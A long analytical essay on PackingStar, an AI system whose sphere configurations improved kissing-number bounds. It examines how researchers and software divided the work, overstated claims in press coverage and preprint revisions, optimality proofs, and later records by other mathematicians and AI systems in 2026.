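王 ended with practical uses. According to the report, NovaInspire now offers PackingStar's operators and methods to support "high-dimensional optimisation" in areas such as new materials and drug discovery. The report doesn't name a material, a drug or a research group that has benefited.

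Some of PackingStar's engineering could well be useful elsewhere, since almost any large search runs better with fast matrix routines and checkpoints. The geometry is much harder to reuse because PackingStar's moves depend on a short list of permitted cosines, and a chemist has no comparable list for a drug molecule.

The kissing problem and the search for drug molecules both involve enormous numbers of possibilities, but they have little else in common. "High-dimensional" also means something different in each. In the kissing problem, 25 dimensions are 25 independent directions in the space that contains the spheres. A drug molecule sits in three-dimensional space, and the "dimensions" of the search are the features a chemist can vary, such as which atoms to use and how to join them.

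SAIS could test the claim by running the same materials search with and without the routines from PackingStar, then comparing the time taken and the quality of the candidates. The only speed-up in the newspaper report is for PackingStar itself.

### What the coverage did to the claims

After AlphaEvolve's record in 2025, the press had presented work on the problem as a contest between humans and AI. Popular Science's *Human outsmarts Google DeepMind AI, solving centuries-old ‘kissing problem’* celebrated a human win, although nobody had solved the problem. AlphaEvolve had beaten Ganzhinov's record in 11 dimensions, while his records in 10 and 14 dimensions still stood. Patric Östergård, Ganzhinov's thesis adviser, told HIIT that AI was "far from omnipotent". The story in February 2026 was about companionship instead, with much the same overstatement.

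Claims about practical uses became stronger as the story spread. 王 had described the kissing problem as closely related to satellite communication, quantum coding and data compression, which is fair for the subject as a whole. The online news digest *Chinese scientists push limits of 300-year-old math problem in sphere packing* says in its main text that solutions "can help solve problems" in such fields, but in the bullet points above it that they "unlock advances". The bullet points also credit the AI with finding optimal packings above 24 dimensions, although the researchers had written that PackingStar can't prove optimality, and they give the kissing number for dimension 24 as 196,950 instead of 196,560.

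AcademicJobs reported the new bounds accurately, including the exact figure of 238,350 in 31 dimensions, a gain of 5,476. Its explanations are less reliable. It links the 240 spheres in eight dimensions to the Leech lattice, when they come from a different structure called E8, and it describes rational cosines as integers. It attributes the slogan "Seeds to spheres—AI unlocks limits" to Qi Yuan, the president of SAIS, without saying where Qi used it. It also tells readers to wait for proofs of the bounds, although the configurations themselves prove them.

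Simon Wang followed the sources more closely but overstated what was new. One slide presents the gains, from 8 spheres in 25 dimensions to 5,476 in 31, as exponential growth and a sign of fundamentally better construction strategies. But the gains fall from 1,224 in 29 dimensions to 456 in 30, and PackingStar mostly kept the 2016 team's construction.

According to another slide, the AI proved mathematicians wrong about a decades-old assumption that the best arrangements are antipodal, with every sphere opposite another. Mathematicians had already set records without that symmetry a year before PackingStar. In Cohn and Li's 21-dimensional arrangement, each of the 2,048 extra vectors has coordinates of equal size that differ only in sign. The opposite of such a vector would differ from it in all 21 signs, but no two of the extra vectors differ in more than 16. The other vectors all have zeros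 among their coordinates, so they can't be the opposites either. 王 had claimed, more modestly and accurately, that PackingStar found asymmetric configurations that equal existing records.

Simon Wang's slides correctly describe the result in 13 dimensions as the first rational advance since 1971. His later letter to the South China Morning Post calls it "the first advance in 13 dimensions since 1971", which overlooks the larger configuration from 1999. An AI assistant had checked the draft against the sources sentence by sentence.

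## How the researchers and the AI divided the work

王 described a routine in which people set limits, the AI searches within them, and people then check and interpret the results. This is a fair outline of the project, but setting the limits involved a great deal of work. The preprint and its supplement give enough detail to divide the project into nine stages.

| Stage | What people did | What software did |
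|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | All of it | Nothing |
| Recasting it as a matrix game | All of it | Nothing |
| Choosing the cosine lists | Designed a simulation and chose lists from its results | Ran the simulation and counted cosines |
| Restricting the search | Chose the dimension, the angle limit and any extra rules | Abandoned unpromising branches |
| Searching | Set up and ran the experiments | Built, cut back and rebuilt configurations |
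| Recognising structure | Interpreted the matrices and found general recipes | Grouped vectors with matching counts of cosines |
| Checking | Wrote the verification code | Did the arithmetic |
| Proving | Chose the methods and wrote the proofs | Solved equations and ran through finite lists of cases |
| Writing | Five of the nine authors | Nothing reported |

PackingStar itself did most of the work only in the search. The software for checking and proving was separate and fairly conventional.

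### How the Corrector came about

The researchers made one of their main contributions while the program was failing. According to Simon Wang's slides, *Kissing Number & PackingStar*, which retell the story from Peking University's video, the team first placed spheres by their coordinates. This worked up to eight dimensions, but then numerical errors ruined the search. The team then switched to cosines, which a researcher in the video compared to turning a fill-in-the-blank exam into a multiple-choice test. With only the Filler, this version stalled at eight or nine dimensions.

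The team failed in 14 dimensions for half a year, over thousands of experiments, until one of its mathematicians deleted a few badly placed spheres by hand. The program could then recover the known 1,932. The researchers built the Corrector to make such deletions automatically. These details are second-hand because they come from slides that an AI assistant wrote, but they fit the preprint's test without the Corrector, in which 14 dimensions had one of the widest gaps.

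A person supplied the idea of deleting spheres, and the Corrector network learned which ones to delete. It learned from whether a configuration grew after its own deletions, not from the mathematician's deletions. Simon Wang's conclusion, in a letter included in the slides, that the team taught their machine to mimic human instinct is therefore not quite accurate.

### What each author did

Ma and colleagues list the contributions of all nine authors. Chengdong Ma, who gives a student email address at Peking University, conceived and led the project and devised the matrix game and the learning method. Zhaowei Tao developed the geometric measures and interpreted the configurations. Tao and Ma wrote the mathematical analysis in the supplement, and Minghao Liu worked with both of them to find the recurring cosines. Ma, Tao, Liu, Pengyu Li and Haojun Chen wrote the code. Zihao Mao contributed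 practical insights into lattices and error-correcting codes, "particularly for the 31-dimensional construction".

Qi Yuan, the president of SAIS, and Cheng Yuan, its vice-dean, led the engineering team and gave directions for improving the basic routines, parallel computing and training stability. They and Yaodong Yang of Peking University provided the computing resources. Neither Qi nor Cheng is listed in the statement as contributing to the game, the experiments, the mathematical analysis or the writing. They are the only authors affiliated with Fudan, so Fudan's listed contribution was also engineering and computing.

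SAIS contributed more than that. The joint first authors, Ma, Tao and Li, are affiliated with both SAIS and Peking University. Counting them under both institutions, the preprint has seven authors from Peking University and five from SAIS. The double affiliations make it impossible to credit the central ideas to one institution, so SAIS can fairly claim the project as its own work, but not sole credit for it.

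The preprint uses the word "discovered" loosely. In the contribution statement, Liu, Ma and Tao "discovered" the cosines, although a program generated the configurations that contained them. Elsewhere, PackingStar "discovers" new bounds while following rules and pursuing a goal that people chose. Both uses are normal, so readers can't tell from the verb alone whether a person or a program did the decisive work.

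### "Without any human-designed priors"

In an earlier version of the preprint, Ma and colleagues described PackingStar as working "without any human-designed priors". A prior here is knowledge about the answer that people build into a search before it starts.

The claim looks wrong for dimensions 25 to 31. The researchers let the search for S, the set of vectors to tilt, use only the shortest vectors of the Leech lattice, and they kept the 2011 team's method of tilting. In 25 dimensions, 196,064 of the 197,056 spheres, or 99.5 percent, are exactly where they would be in Leech's 1967 arrangement.

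The claim makes more sense if a prior means a template for the answer, such as the symmetry groups Mikhail Ganzhinov used to set the 2022 records. The rules of PackingStar's game don't require any particular symmetry, or that every sphere have the same number of neighbours. The spheres in the 12-dimensional configuration of 81 do all have the same number, but by the researchers' account that configuration grew from smaller pieces the program had assembled itself. Those pieces wouldn't count as human priors in this sense, even if mathematicians already knew them.

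One can defend the Leech restriction in a similar way. The 2011 construction had already narrowed the problem to finding a large set S of Leech vectors, so the restriction is part of the problem and doesn't reveal which vectors to choose. The 2016 team worked under the same restriction, so it is fair to compare their 488 vectors with PackingStar's 496.

Still, people had to choose that narrower problem, and their choice ruled out nearly all of the Filler's possible moves. The cosine lists also drew on expert knowledge, as did the labels from number theory that the program uses to group similar branches. The claim of "no human-designed priors" was therefore inaccurate, although "no template for S" would have been accurate.

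The step from 488 to 496 is harder to classify. According to the paper's main text, PackingStar sampled many sets of 488 vectors and revealed one with unusual symmetry. This set contains part of the 288-vector arrangement in 16 dimensions that mathematicians had proved optimal. Breaking up the set and restarting from a piece of it led to 496. According to Simon Wang's slides, the breakthrough in 25 dimensions came from a strange fragment in the 200th experiment.

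It is unclear from the supplement whether the program or a person chose this piece as a seed. If the program isolated and chose it, the program found a route that people had missed. If a person recognised a famous arrangement and fed it back in, human knowledge guided the search at the crucial point. The procedure in the supplement stores every piece automatically, but the settings for the next game depend on "the intended continuation experiment", which sounds like a human decision.

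Ma and colleagues removed the "no priors" sentence from the main text in the June 2026 version, but they still criticise earlier approaches for relying heavily on human-designed structures. The implied contrast with their own approach is reasonable for the contents of S, though they use the same lattice around S as the earlier teams.

### Making sense of the matrices

PackingStar produces a large table of cosines with no explanation. According to the slides, one team member said in the university's video that interpreting the AI's data took more of their time than anything else, and compared the job to being an "interpreter of the gods".

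In 13 dimensions, for example, one configuration has 1,146 vectors. Two small groups stand out when one counts how many times each cosine occurs between a vector and the others. One group has 84 vectors and lies in seven dimensions, and the other has 54 and lies in six. The remaining 1,008 vectors all have the same counts if cosines with the two small groups are left out. Each of these 1,008 vectors combines, in equal parts, a vector from the best known kissing configuration in six dimensions, which has 72 vectors, and one from the best known in seven, which has 126.

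Ma and colleagues turned this observation into a general method. They divide the 72 vectors into nine groups of 8 and the 126 into nine groups of 14, so that any two vectors in the same group are at least 90° apart. They pair each group of 8 with a group of 14 and combine every vector in one with every vector in the other.

The cosine between two combined vectors is the average of the cosines between their parts. If both parts differ, each cosine is at most 1/2, and so is the average. If only one part differs, its two versions come from the same group and have a cosine of at most 0. The other part contributes 1, so the average is again at most 1/2. Adding the two small groups gives

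9 × 8 × 14 + 54 + 84 = 1,146.

The recipe also works with two copies of the seven-dimensional configuration, where it gives 9 × 14 × 14 + 84 + 84 = 1,932. The team had failed to obtain this number in 14 dimensions for half a year. The recipe reproduces the best known numbers in 6, 8, 12 and 16 dimensions too. None of these is a new record, but a single construction, which people worked out from an example the program supplied, now accounts for several results that had seemed separate.

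In an earlier version of the preprint, the researchers thanked Henry Cohn, who is not an author, for help in identifying structures. In June 2026 they thanked Cohn more generally for discussions, comments and suggestions on generalised kissing configurations.

The supplement gives a better idea of what this help may have been. It explains the 252 vectors in 14 dimensions through what the researchers call "Cohn's construction". The construction starts with 56 vectors in one seven-dimensional space. It then takes seven of the nine groups of 14 from a second seven-dimensional space, assigns each group to a different axis of the first space, and tilts a copy of the group in each direction along that axis. The total is

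56 + 7 × 2 × 14 = 252.

Different choices of groups and axes give three distinct configurations. Cohn's online list credits Ma and colleagues with the 252 vectors, and they name this explanation after him. The explanation is incomplete, because PackingStar also found versions with some opposite vectors missing, which the construction doesn't produce.

The most symmetric version of PackingStar's 17-dimensional result contains two separate sets of 288 vectors, both drawn from the 4,320 shortest vectors of the Barnes–Wall lattice. Since 4,320 is 15 × 288, the researchers asked whether fifteen such sets could fill the whole arrangement. They designed an exhaustive computer search, which showed that no more than twelve can fit without sharing vectors.

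### The 42 triangles in 31 dimensions

The largest of the new records, in 31 dimensions, depends on an arrangement that people still can't explain. The Leech lattice takes up 24 of those dimensions, leaving seven. The best known kissing configuration in seven dimensions has 126 vectors, which provide the directions for tilting copies of the Leech vectors. As in the lower dimensions, using three directions that form an equilateral triangle adds two spheres for each tilted vector, while using two opposite directions adds only one.

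Triangles therefore make better use of the 126 directions. Ma and colleagues report that PackingStar divided all of them into 42 triangles, so that the gain per vector of S, added up over all the triangles, is 84. The previous construction had reached 75. With 496 vectors in each set and 126 extra spheres, the total is

196,560 + 84 × 496 + 126 = 238,350.

No other division of the 126 directions could give more than 84, because at most three directions can all be 120° or more apart.

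A short proof in the supplement shows that the 42 triangles cannot come from splitting 21 regular hexagons in two, which would be the natural way to look for them. The 126 vectors lie on 63 axes, and a rule from finite geometry marks 28 of these. Each hexagon uses three axes, of which an odd number are marked. If 21 hexagons covered all the axes, the number of marked axes would be a sum of 21 odd numbers, which is odd, but 28 is even. The researchers leave open the geometric explanation of how the triangles fit together.

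This may be the best example of the AI finding something that people hadn't thought of, but it isn't clear how PackingStar found it. The game in the supplement adds and deletes vectors, and the program later groups vectors by their counts of cosines. All 126 vectors have the same counts, so they would end up in a single group. The published method has no step that divides a finished configuration into triangles.

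Either the researchers gave PackingStar a modified task or they used another program. Dividing a finite set into non-overlapping triangles is a standard puzzle that ordinary software can often solve. The harder step may have been deciding to look for such a division. Mao's insights could have been important here, since the contribution statement singles out this construction, but it doesn't describe those insights.

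### Who found the 352 vectors in 22 dimensions?

The records also include a configuration whose credit changed between versions of the preprint. It has 352 vectors in 22 dimensions, up from the previous best of 338, and no two of them have a cosine above 1/5. That limit describes spheres that all touch the same four mutually touching spheres.

In the third version, current in February 2026, the researchers marked the configuration as a human improvement inspired by PackingStar. Simon Wang's slides quote a consistent passage from the preprint, where the researchers write that "subsequent human-designed configurations" improved bounds in several dimensions, including 22, and present them as feedback between AI and mathematics.

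In the June version, Ma and colleagues include the 352 vectors among 15 bounds that PackingStar improved. In their table, they mark only a 78-dimensional configuration as a construction that people obtained by analysing the program's data. They now write in the main text that PackingStar "finds" the 352 vectors.

The supplement doesn't explain the change. It gives detailed constructions for the records in 13, 14, 17 and 25 to 31 dimensions, but not for the one in 22. According to the supplement, mathematicians already knew this arrangement as an equiangular tight frame, a very regular set of lines that all meet at the same angle, but nobody had recognised it as a record for this kissing problem before PackingStar.

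The 352 vectors point both ways along 176 lines, and any two of the lines meet at an angle with cosine 1/5. A standard formula limits the number of such lines in n dimensions to n(1 − a²)/(1 − na²), where a is the cosine and na² is less than 1. For n = 22 and a = 1/5 it gives

22 × (24/25) / (3/25) = 176.

The arrangement is therefore the largest possible with cosines of only −1, −1/5 and 1/5. The researchers also considered using −3/5 instead of −1, but calculated that this would allow at most 336 vectors, fewer than the old record.

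There are at least three possible reasons for the new credit:

- PackingStar may have found the 352 vectors in a later run. In that case people already knew the number and the cosines, so the run reproduced their result.
- The program may have found them before February, and the earlier mark was a mistake.
- The researchers may have decided that a human construction based on the program's output should count as PackingStar's.

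A dated record of the run would settle the question. Without one, the February credit is more convincing, because the researchers wrote it closer to the event and described the human role in two places. The 352 vectors are a valid record either way. But the example was first used to show people learning from the AI and was later used to show the AI making a discovery itself, with no public explanation for the change.

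### What "partner" could mean

Ma and colleagues say that earlier systems established AI as "a powerful tool" in mathematics, and they call their own project both "human-AI collaborative" discovery and "AI-assisted mathematics". Among other earlier work, they cite a study of knots in which machine learning detected patterns that led mathematicians to new conjectures and proofs. PackingStar's role was similar, except that it constructs mathematical objects, which usually exist already in such studies.

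The researchers alone set PackingStar's goal, though people often expect a research partner to have a say in it. They choose the dimension and the angle limit, and the program always tries to make the matrix larger. It can't decide that a smaller but more symmetric configuration would be more interesting, or that it should move on from 14 dimensions.

PackingStar comes closer to being a partner when it proposes things that people hadn't considered. Its 1,146 vectors led to a general recipe, and its two sets of 288 led to a question about the Barnes–Wall lattice. In both cases, however, the program proposed an object and people supplied the idea. Showing people something unexpected isn't enough to make it a colleague, since a telescope can do that too. PackingStar does more than a telescope because it learns from its failures and chooses what to try next, but only within the rules of its game.

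Unlike a partner, PackingStar also can't explain why a configuration works or indicate whether the same idea might work elsewhere, though its groups of similar vectors give useful clues. For the 42 triangles, for example, the researchers have the complete answer but still lack an explanation.

The program also cannot take responsibility for mistakes, which is why many journals refuse to list AI systems as authors. The supplement gives the record in 13 dimensions as 1,154 in one place and 1,152 in another, and only the authors can correct that. If one of the configurations contained an overlap, they would also have to withdraw the claim.

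The best argument for calling the AI a "partner" is that most mathematicians would call a student who did the same work a collaborator. Suppose a student had brought the team 1,146 vectors in 13 dimensions, with no explanation, and the team had then found a general recipe in them. The student would have chosen neither the problem nor the method, and would have missed the most interesting part of the result, but a partner can be useful without being an equal or planning the work.

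People added the Corrector because the program failed in 14 dimensions, and they learned something from the configurations the new version produced. Simon Wang calls this a creative loop and argues that each side transformed the other. People did change the program, but by rewriting its code. Unlike the student, PackingStar didn't understand their advice and couldn't question it.

The comparison would also apply to earlier programs. The 2016 simulated annealing program found sets of 488 vectors that its makers couldn't have written down themselves, and nobody called it a partner. If finding a surprising object is enough, mathematicians have had such partners for decades, and the word doesn't describe a new stage of research. PackingStar has a somewhat better claim because people could learn more from its configurations, but that also depended on Tao, Cohn and others knowing what to look for.

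The AI can reasonably be described loosely as a "partner" in the search and the exchanges around it. The institute's stronger description from July 2025, a research partner throughout a project, doesn't fit, because people alone chose the problem, designed the game and took responsibility for the results. The researchers' own term, "AI-assisted mathematics", is more accurate.

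## After February 2026: the revised paper and other AI mathematics

Ma and colleagues posted a fourth version of their preprint on June 2, 2026, and a fifth on September 22. The publicity in February was about broken records, but in the June version they present the records as products of a larger project, the study of whole families of equally large configurations. By the end of September, other researchers and another AI system had beaten all seven of PackingStar's bounds on the ordinary kissing number.

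### Fifteen bounds

The revised paper lists 15 improved bounds, two more than 王's list of 13. One addition is the configuration of 352 vectors in 22 dimensions, the credit for which had changed since February. The other has 704 vectors in 18 dimensions, with no cosine between two vectors above 1/3, so it could be the neighbourhood of one sphere in a 19-dimensional kissing configuration. PackingStar found it by extending a configuration of 512 vectors in 16 dimensions.

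In the new abstract, Ma and colleagues write that the 15 bounds had held for decades, but at least seven of them, in dimensions 25 to 31, dated only from 2016. Ma and colleagues now describe the project as a whole more cautiously, calling it "an early example" of AI-driven progress on a major problem rather than the first systematic breakthrough, as they had earlier claimed.

### From records to families

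The revised paper mainly studies what Ma and colleagues call an extremal configuration space. For a given dimension and list of cosines, this space contains every configuration of the record size, counting those that differ only by a rotation or reflection as one. The researchers compare these configurations because one may lead to a larger configuration in another dimension while the others do not.

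In 12 dimensions, for example, PackingStar found several different configurations of 81 vectors with no cosine above 1/4. The most symmetric one combines the Schläfli configuration, which has 27 vectors in six dimensions with cosines 1/4 and −1/2, with an equilateral triangle in the plane. Pairing one of the 27 vectors with a corner of the triangle gives a vector in 6 × 2 = 12 dimensions. The cosine between two different vectors built this way is the product of the cosines between their parts. Two different corners have cosine −1/2, so the only possible cosines are 1/4, −1/2 and −1/8.

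This also explains the 36 contacts in Simon Wang's charts. Each Schläfli vector has cosine 1/4 with 16 others and −1/2 with the remaining 10. A combined vector therefore touches 16 vectors that share its corner and 10 × 2 = 20 that don't.

The larger records with the same angle limit, 405 vectors in 20 dimensions and 567 in 21, are built from blocks of 81 vectors. The 405-vector arrangement also has several versions, and in the researchers' search the one that extended to 567 vectors was the most symmetric.

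The 704 vectors in 18 dimensions follow a similar pattern. In the Leech arrangement, each sphere touches 4,600 others, which give a well-known configuration in 23 dimensions with the same limit of 1/3. Only the most symmetric version of the 704 is a slice of that configuration. Taking that 18-dimensional slice would have given this record without AI, but apparently nobody had done it before.

These cases suggest a rule of thumb, that it is best to build on the most symmetric member of a family. They don't establish it, because PackingStar only samples a family and may miss members. Its results also show that members of the same family can differ considerably. In 13 dimensions, two of the configurations of 1,146 vectors have the same list of cosines and a main block of 1,008 vectors, but in one configuration every vector in the main block has its opposite in that block, while in the other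 none does.

Other mathematicians were also studying families of configurations, sometimes more completely. Takhanov and Yun say they classified all the largest solutions of a related combinatorial problem, which gave 1,579 different arrangements of 840 spheres in 12 dimensions. They posted that work on the same day as the PackingStar revision. Later in June, they and a colleague deformed an arrangement of 840 spheres and fitted in an 841st, a new record. Studying many equally good configurations is therefore a sound idea, but it isn't specific to PackingStar or to AI.

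### Optimal with three cosines

The revision also adds proofs of optimality, which the first version lacked. Ma and colleagues prove that 81, 405 and 567 are the largest possible sizes in 12, 20 and 21 dimensions if the only permitted cosines are −1/2, −1/8 and 1/4.

The linear programming method gives all three limits at once. Take the polynomial

f(t) = (t + 1/2)(t + 1/8)(t − 1/4),

which is zero at each permitted cosine. Its value at 1 is 81/64, and its constant coefficient in n dimensions is 3/(8n) − 1/64. Dividing the first by the second gives an upper bound of

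81n / (24 − n)

vectors, for any n below 24. This is 81 for n = 12, 405 for n = 20 and 567 for n = 21. It is also 27 for n = 6, the size of the Schläfli configuration, and 891 for n = 22, the number of spheres in the Leech arrangement that touch both of two touching spheres. One formula therefore fits the whole series, which is good evidence that these configurations belong together.

The proof doesn't settle the generalised kissing numbers, because those allow every cosine up to 1/4. The polynomial is positive between −1/2 and −1/8 (at −1/4, for example, it equals 1/64), so pairs of vectors with cosines in that range would increase a sum that must stay low for the proof to work. A configuration with enough such pairs might have more than 81 vectors in 12 dimensions. Similarly, one in 22 dimensions might have more than 352.

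A restriction on cosines can exclude the best arrangement, as it does in 13 dimensions. Ma and colleagues think the regularity of their configurations suggests that these arrangements may be optimal even without the restriction, but they leave the question open.

### A code from the Fischer group

The largest configuration in the revision has 142,155 vectors in 78 dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between any two is at most 1/4. It comes from the Fischer group Fi22, one of the 26 sporadic finite simple groups, which belong to none of the infinite families.

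Fi22 can permute a set of 142,155 objects. If each object gets its own axis in a space of 142,155 dimensions, the permutations become rotations and reflections that all preserve a certain 78-dimensional subspace. Projecting each axis onto that subspace and rescaling the projection to length 1 gives the 142,155 vectors. PackingStar's records in 12, 20 and 21 dimensions are slices of this set, as is the 22-dimensional configuration of 891 vectors.

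People built this code by analysing PackingStar's data. The program found the small configurations, and mathematicians recognised that a known group could connect them. But the researchers write in the main text that PackingStar establishes the connection between Fi22 and the symmetries of the Leech lattice. That credits the program with too much. The formula above gives no information in 78 dimensions, so it can't show whether the code is optimal.

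Cohn adapted a PackingStar construction to produce 867 vectors in 18 dimensions, which is a better test of whether outsiders can use the program's output. The smallest angle between these vectors is about 69.1°, compared with about 70.5° for the 704 vectors in the same dimension, so reducing the angle by less than a degree and a half makes room for 163 more vectors. Cohn's table of spherical codes is organised around this trade-off between the number of points and the smallest angle.

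### Still a preprint

No journal is known to have published the PackingStar paper. In late September 2026, Yang and colleagues were still citing it as a preprint, in its fifth version.

Ten months without publication isn't unusual in this subject. The 2016 records above 24 dimensions appeared in a journal the following year, and Ganzhinov's 2022 preprint was published in 2025. Publication would add little confidence in the bounds, since anyone can check them by arithmetic. Peer review could matter more for the claims about what the program did on its own, because a referee could ask for the logs of particular runs.

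### How others beat the seven bounds

In September 2026, Takhanov and Yun raised the bound in every dimension from 25 to 31, starting from PackingStar's configurations. In dimensions 25 to 29, they moved the tilted vectors slightly to make room for one or two more spheres. They used different methods in dimensions 30 and 31.

In 31 dimensions, Takhanov and Yun applied the same rotation to all the tilted vectors, but only to the parts that lie in the seven spare dimensions. This preserves the cosines among the tilted vectors and between the tilted and untouched vectors, but it moves the tilted vectors relative to the 126 added spheres. Those spheres have 56 especially wide gaps between them. A gap can hold two new spheres if they lean in opposite directions in the other 24 dimensions. The search filled two gaps, adding four spheres. In 30 dimensions, the researchers first made a similar rotation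 and then turned the tilted block as a whole, which made room for two more spheres.

Larger configurations soon made the gains in 25 and 27 dimensions look small. Yang and colleagues list two that were already on the code-sharing site GitHub, one with 197,579 spheres in 25 dimensions, from a collection by Alexey Kravatskiy, and one with 201,566 in 27, from a contributor named Lindow. Yang and colleagues' own AI system, Qiushi Engine, then added one sphere to each.

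| Dimension | PackingStar | Takhanov and Yun | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,056 | 197,058 | 197,580 |
| 26 | 198,550 | 198,552 | |
| 27 | 200,044 | 200,046 | 201,567 |
| 28 | 204,520 | 204,522 | |
| 29 | 209,496 | 209,497 | |
| 30 | 220,440 | 220,442 | |
| 31 | 238,350 | 238,354 | |

Part of the large gain in 27 dimensions was available from PackingStar's own pieces. There are three spare dimensions, whose best kissing configuration has 12 directions. PackingStar's record uses these directions in a way that adds seven spheres for every vector of S. But the 12 directions can form four separate triangles, each of which adds two. Yang and colleagues describe this arrangement, with PackingStar's sets of 496 vectors. It gives

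196,560 + 8 × 496 + 12 = 200,540,

or 496 more than PackingStar's bound. So the project that divided 126 directions into 42 triangles in 31 dimensions overlooked a division into four triangles in 27. A program that maximises one configuration at a time doesn't carry a good idea from one dimension to another unless somebody notices it.

These papers deal only with ordinary kissing numbers and leave PackingStar's records at wider angles untouched.

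### A crowded year

PackingStar's improvements in seven dimensions no longer look exceptional, because researchers and AI systems raised the lower bound on the kissing number in at least 33 dimensions in 2026. Besides dimensions 25 to 31, these include 11, 12, 19, 32 to 39, 43 and 45. *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61*, which appeared in November, reports improvements in all 13 of those dimensions.

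Qiushi Engine accounts for 19 of the 33. Yang and colleagues at Zhejiang University describe it as an autonomous system of several AI agents, which carried out the searches, the mathematical analysis and the computer checks. It changed its approach from one dimension to the next. In 38 dimensions, it started from a configuration by Kravatskiy that tilts all 196,560 shortest vectors of the Leech lattice and leaves the lattice's own 24-dimensional space empty. The tilts use Ganzhinov's 1,932 directions in the other 14 dimensions, divided into 644 triangles. Qiushi Engine found that certain second-shortest vectors of the lattice would fit in the empty space, and added 144 opposite pairs.

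Less than a month later, Lin (2026), in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32–35 and 37–39*, fitted 6,855 pairs into the same space, nearly 48 times as many. Lin proved that each of the 8,386,560 candidate pairs conflicts with exactly 11,178 others, so even a crude procedure of picking any pair, crossing off its conflicts and repeating must find at least 751. Lin's program started with 5,291 pairs from a randomised version of this procedure, reached 6,623 within three minutes by local search, and later reached 6,855. This raised the bound from 591,900 to 605,322.

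The AI system had the idea of where to put new spheres but fell far short of filling the space, and a person filled the rest with a conventional search method. This reverses the usual division of labour, seen in PackingStar, where people decided where to look and the AI filled the space.

Lin's work in 32 dimensions is also relevant to PackingStar's Corrector, the neural network that chooses which vectors to delete. Lin's problem was to choose as many sets of eight of the 32 coordinates as possible, with no two sets sharing more than four coordinates. Each set adds 128 spheres. Lin's local search stalled at 1,696 sets. Lin then deleted all but 622 sets, and the program rebuilt the collection to 1,706 within three minutes. Further rounds reached 1,713.

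The search used simple rules and random choices, with no neural network, to decide what to delete. This shows that deleting and rebuilding can break a deadlock without any learning, though it doesn't show that the Corrector's training was useless, because the problem is different. All of Lin's searches together ran for about a day and a half on 760 processor cores and a laptop, a modest amount of computing compared with PackingStar's thousand or so GPUs.

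### Ganzhinov's symmetric arrangements

The press compared the records of Ganzhinov, a researcher at Aalto University, with AlphaEvolve's. Ganzhinov had improved three bounds on kissing numbers, and AlphaEvolve had improved one. He told HIIT that he had restricted his search to arrangements "with a high degree of symmetry".

Symmetry can greatly reduce the work. Suppose a group of rotations and reflections carries one starting vector to all the others. Every vector then has the same surroundings, so it is enough to check the starting vector against the rest. For 1,932 vectors, that takes 1,931 comparisons instead of the nearly 1.9 million needed to check every pair. The search also has to choose only the group and the starting vector, but it misses good arrangements with little symmetry.

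Ganzhinov supplied the central idea himself and used a computer for the calculations. The PackingStar project divides the work in the same basic way, but its restriction to a short list of cosines is looser, and it relies much more on computer search. Ganzhinov's results have also lasted well, and his 1,932 vectors in 14 dimensions are now part of the record configuration in 38 dimensions.

Ganzhinov's record in 11 dimensions did not last as well. He thought the bound there could go "well beyond 600", as Popular Science also reported. His adviser suggested that Ganzhinov might retake the lead himself, but AI agents reached 604 first.

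### OpenAI's general models

Murtagh reported in Scientific American in September 2026 (*OpenAI cracks the hidden math that keeps your texts from turning to gibberish*) that OpenAI broke a 48-year-old barrier in high-dimensional sphere packing. Sphere packing is the problem of how densely equal spheres can fill a whole space, while the kissing problem concerns only the spheres that touch a central one. The barrier is probably the limit on density that Grigory Kabatiansky and Vladimir Levenshtein proved in 1978. If so, the advance is a theorem about every possible packing. PackingStar can't prove such a theorem because it only builds examples.

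OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), published on August 1, includes work in high-dimensional geometry and coding theory, and the sphere-packing advance may be among its results. The company says it tests its models on open research problems during development. In one such test in May, an unreleased model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. If the sphere-packing result came about the same way, people chose the problem and checked the answer but didn't have to design a game for it, as PackingStar's researchers did.

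OpenAI calls the disproof AI-generated, so the model apparently supplied the main idea as well as the details.

| Case | Where the main idea came from | What the software did | What people did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganzhinov's three bounds | A person | Calculations | Wrote up the constructions |
| PackingStar | People, for the game and its limits | Searched for configurations | Found the structure, proved and generalised |
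| Qiushi Engine | The AI system, by its makers' account | Searched, analysed and checked | Lin extended the result in 38 dimensions |
| Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | An unreleased OpenAI model, by the company's account | Produced the disproof | Built further work on it |

The last two rows are based on the makers' own accounts of their systems. Qiushi Engine's "autonomous" work also started from published configurations from people and PackingStar.

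### A new paradigm?

Compared with these cases, PackingStar looks more like a late and very capable example of an older method, in which experts define a narrow problem and a program searches for solutions. The SAIS text of July 2025 described an AI that takes part throughout a project, and Qiushi Engine comes much closer to that. Yang and colleagues had already used Qiushi Engine for research in optics, so it wasn't designed for just one family of problems.

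Judging the February announcement only by what came later would be unfair, because PackingStar's first results date from November 2025, before any of the 2026 systems in the table. But the institute's claim was about a new stage of research, which should last longer than the seven months between the announcement and Qiushi Engine's paper.

PackingStar's defenders can fairly reply that its output is exact, inspectable and reusable. A general model's proof may run to many pages, and an error on any of them can go unnoticed unless a computer checks every step. PackingStar's main output is a list of vectors, which readers can check by calculating the cosines themselves, without trusting the program or following its reasoning. They can also see why 578 vectors fit in 17 dimensions, or use a set of 496 to build something else.

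Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, reported in June that an AI result on an Erdős problem was correct but put pressure on three norms of mathematics: checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open to everyone. PackingStar does very well on checking. Its record on credit is mixed, as the 352 vectors show. On openness, the researchers have published all their reported configurations and the code that verifies them.

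Other work on kissing numbers is just as exact as PackingStar's, though. Lin's program checked every pair of spheres in seven new configurations, as many as 296 billion in one of them, in about five minutes on a laptop. Leech's 1967 arrangement is also exact. The kissing problem allows this kind of check whether a person or a machine finds the configuration.

The stronger part of the reply is that later work reused PackingStar's results. Cohn adapted one of its constructions within weeks, and both September papers used its sets of 496 vectors. But general models can also produce reusable ideas. OpenAI says the disproof of the Erdős conjecture had led to further work in mathematics and computer science by August.

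The others reused PackingStar's configurations but not its two-player game or its Corrector. Takhanov and Yun continued with numerical optimisation, Yang and colleagues with a team of AI agents, and Lin with local search. For PackingStar to be a new paradigm of research, people would need to adopt its method as well as its results. The preprint's statement on data and code makes that harder than it should be, because it offers the configurations and the checking code but doesn't mention the search program.
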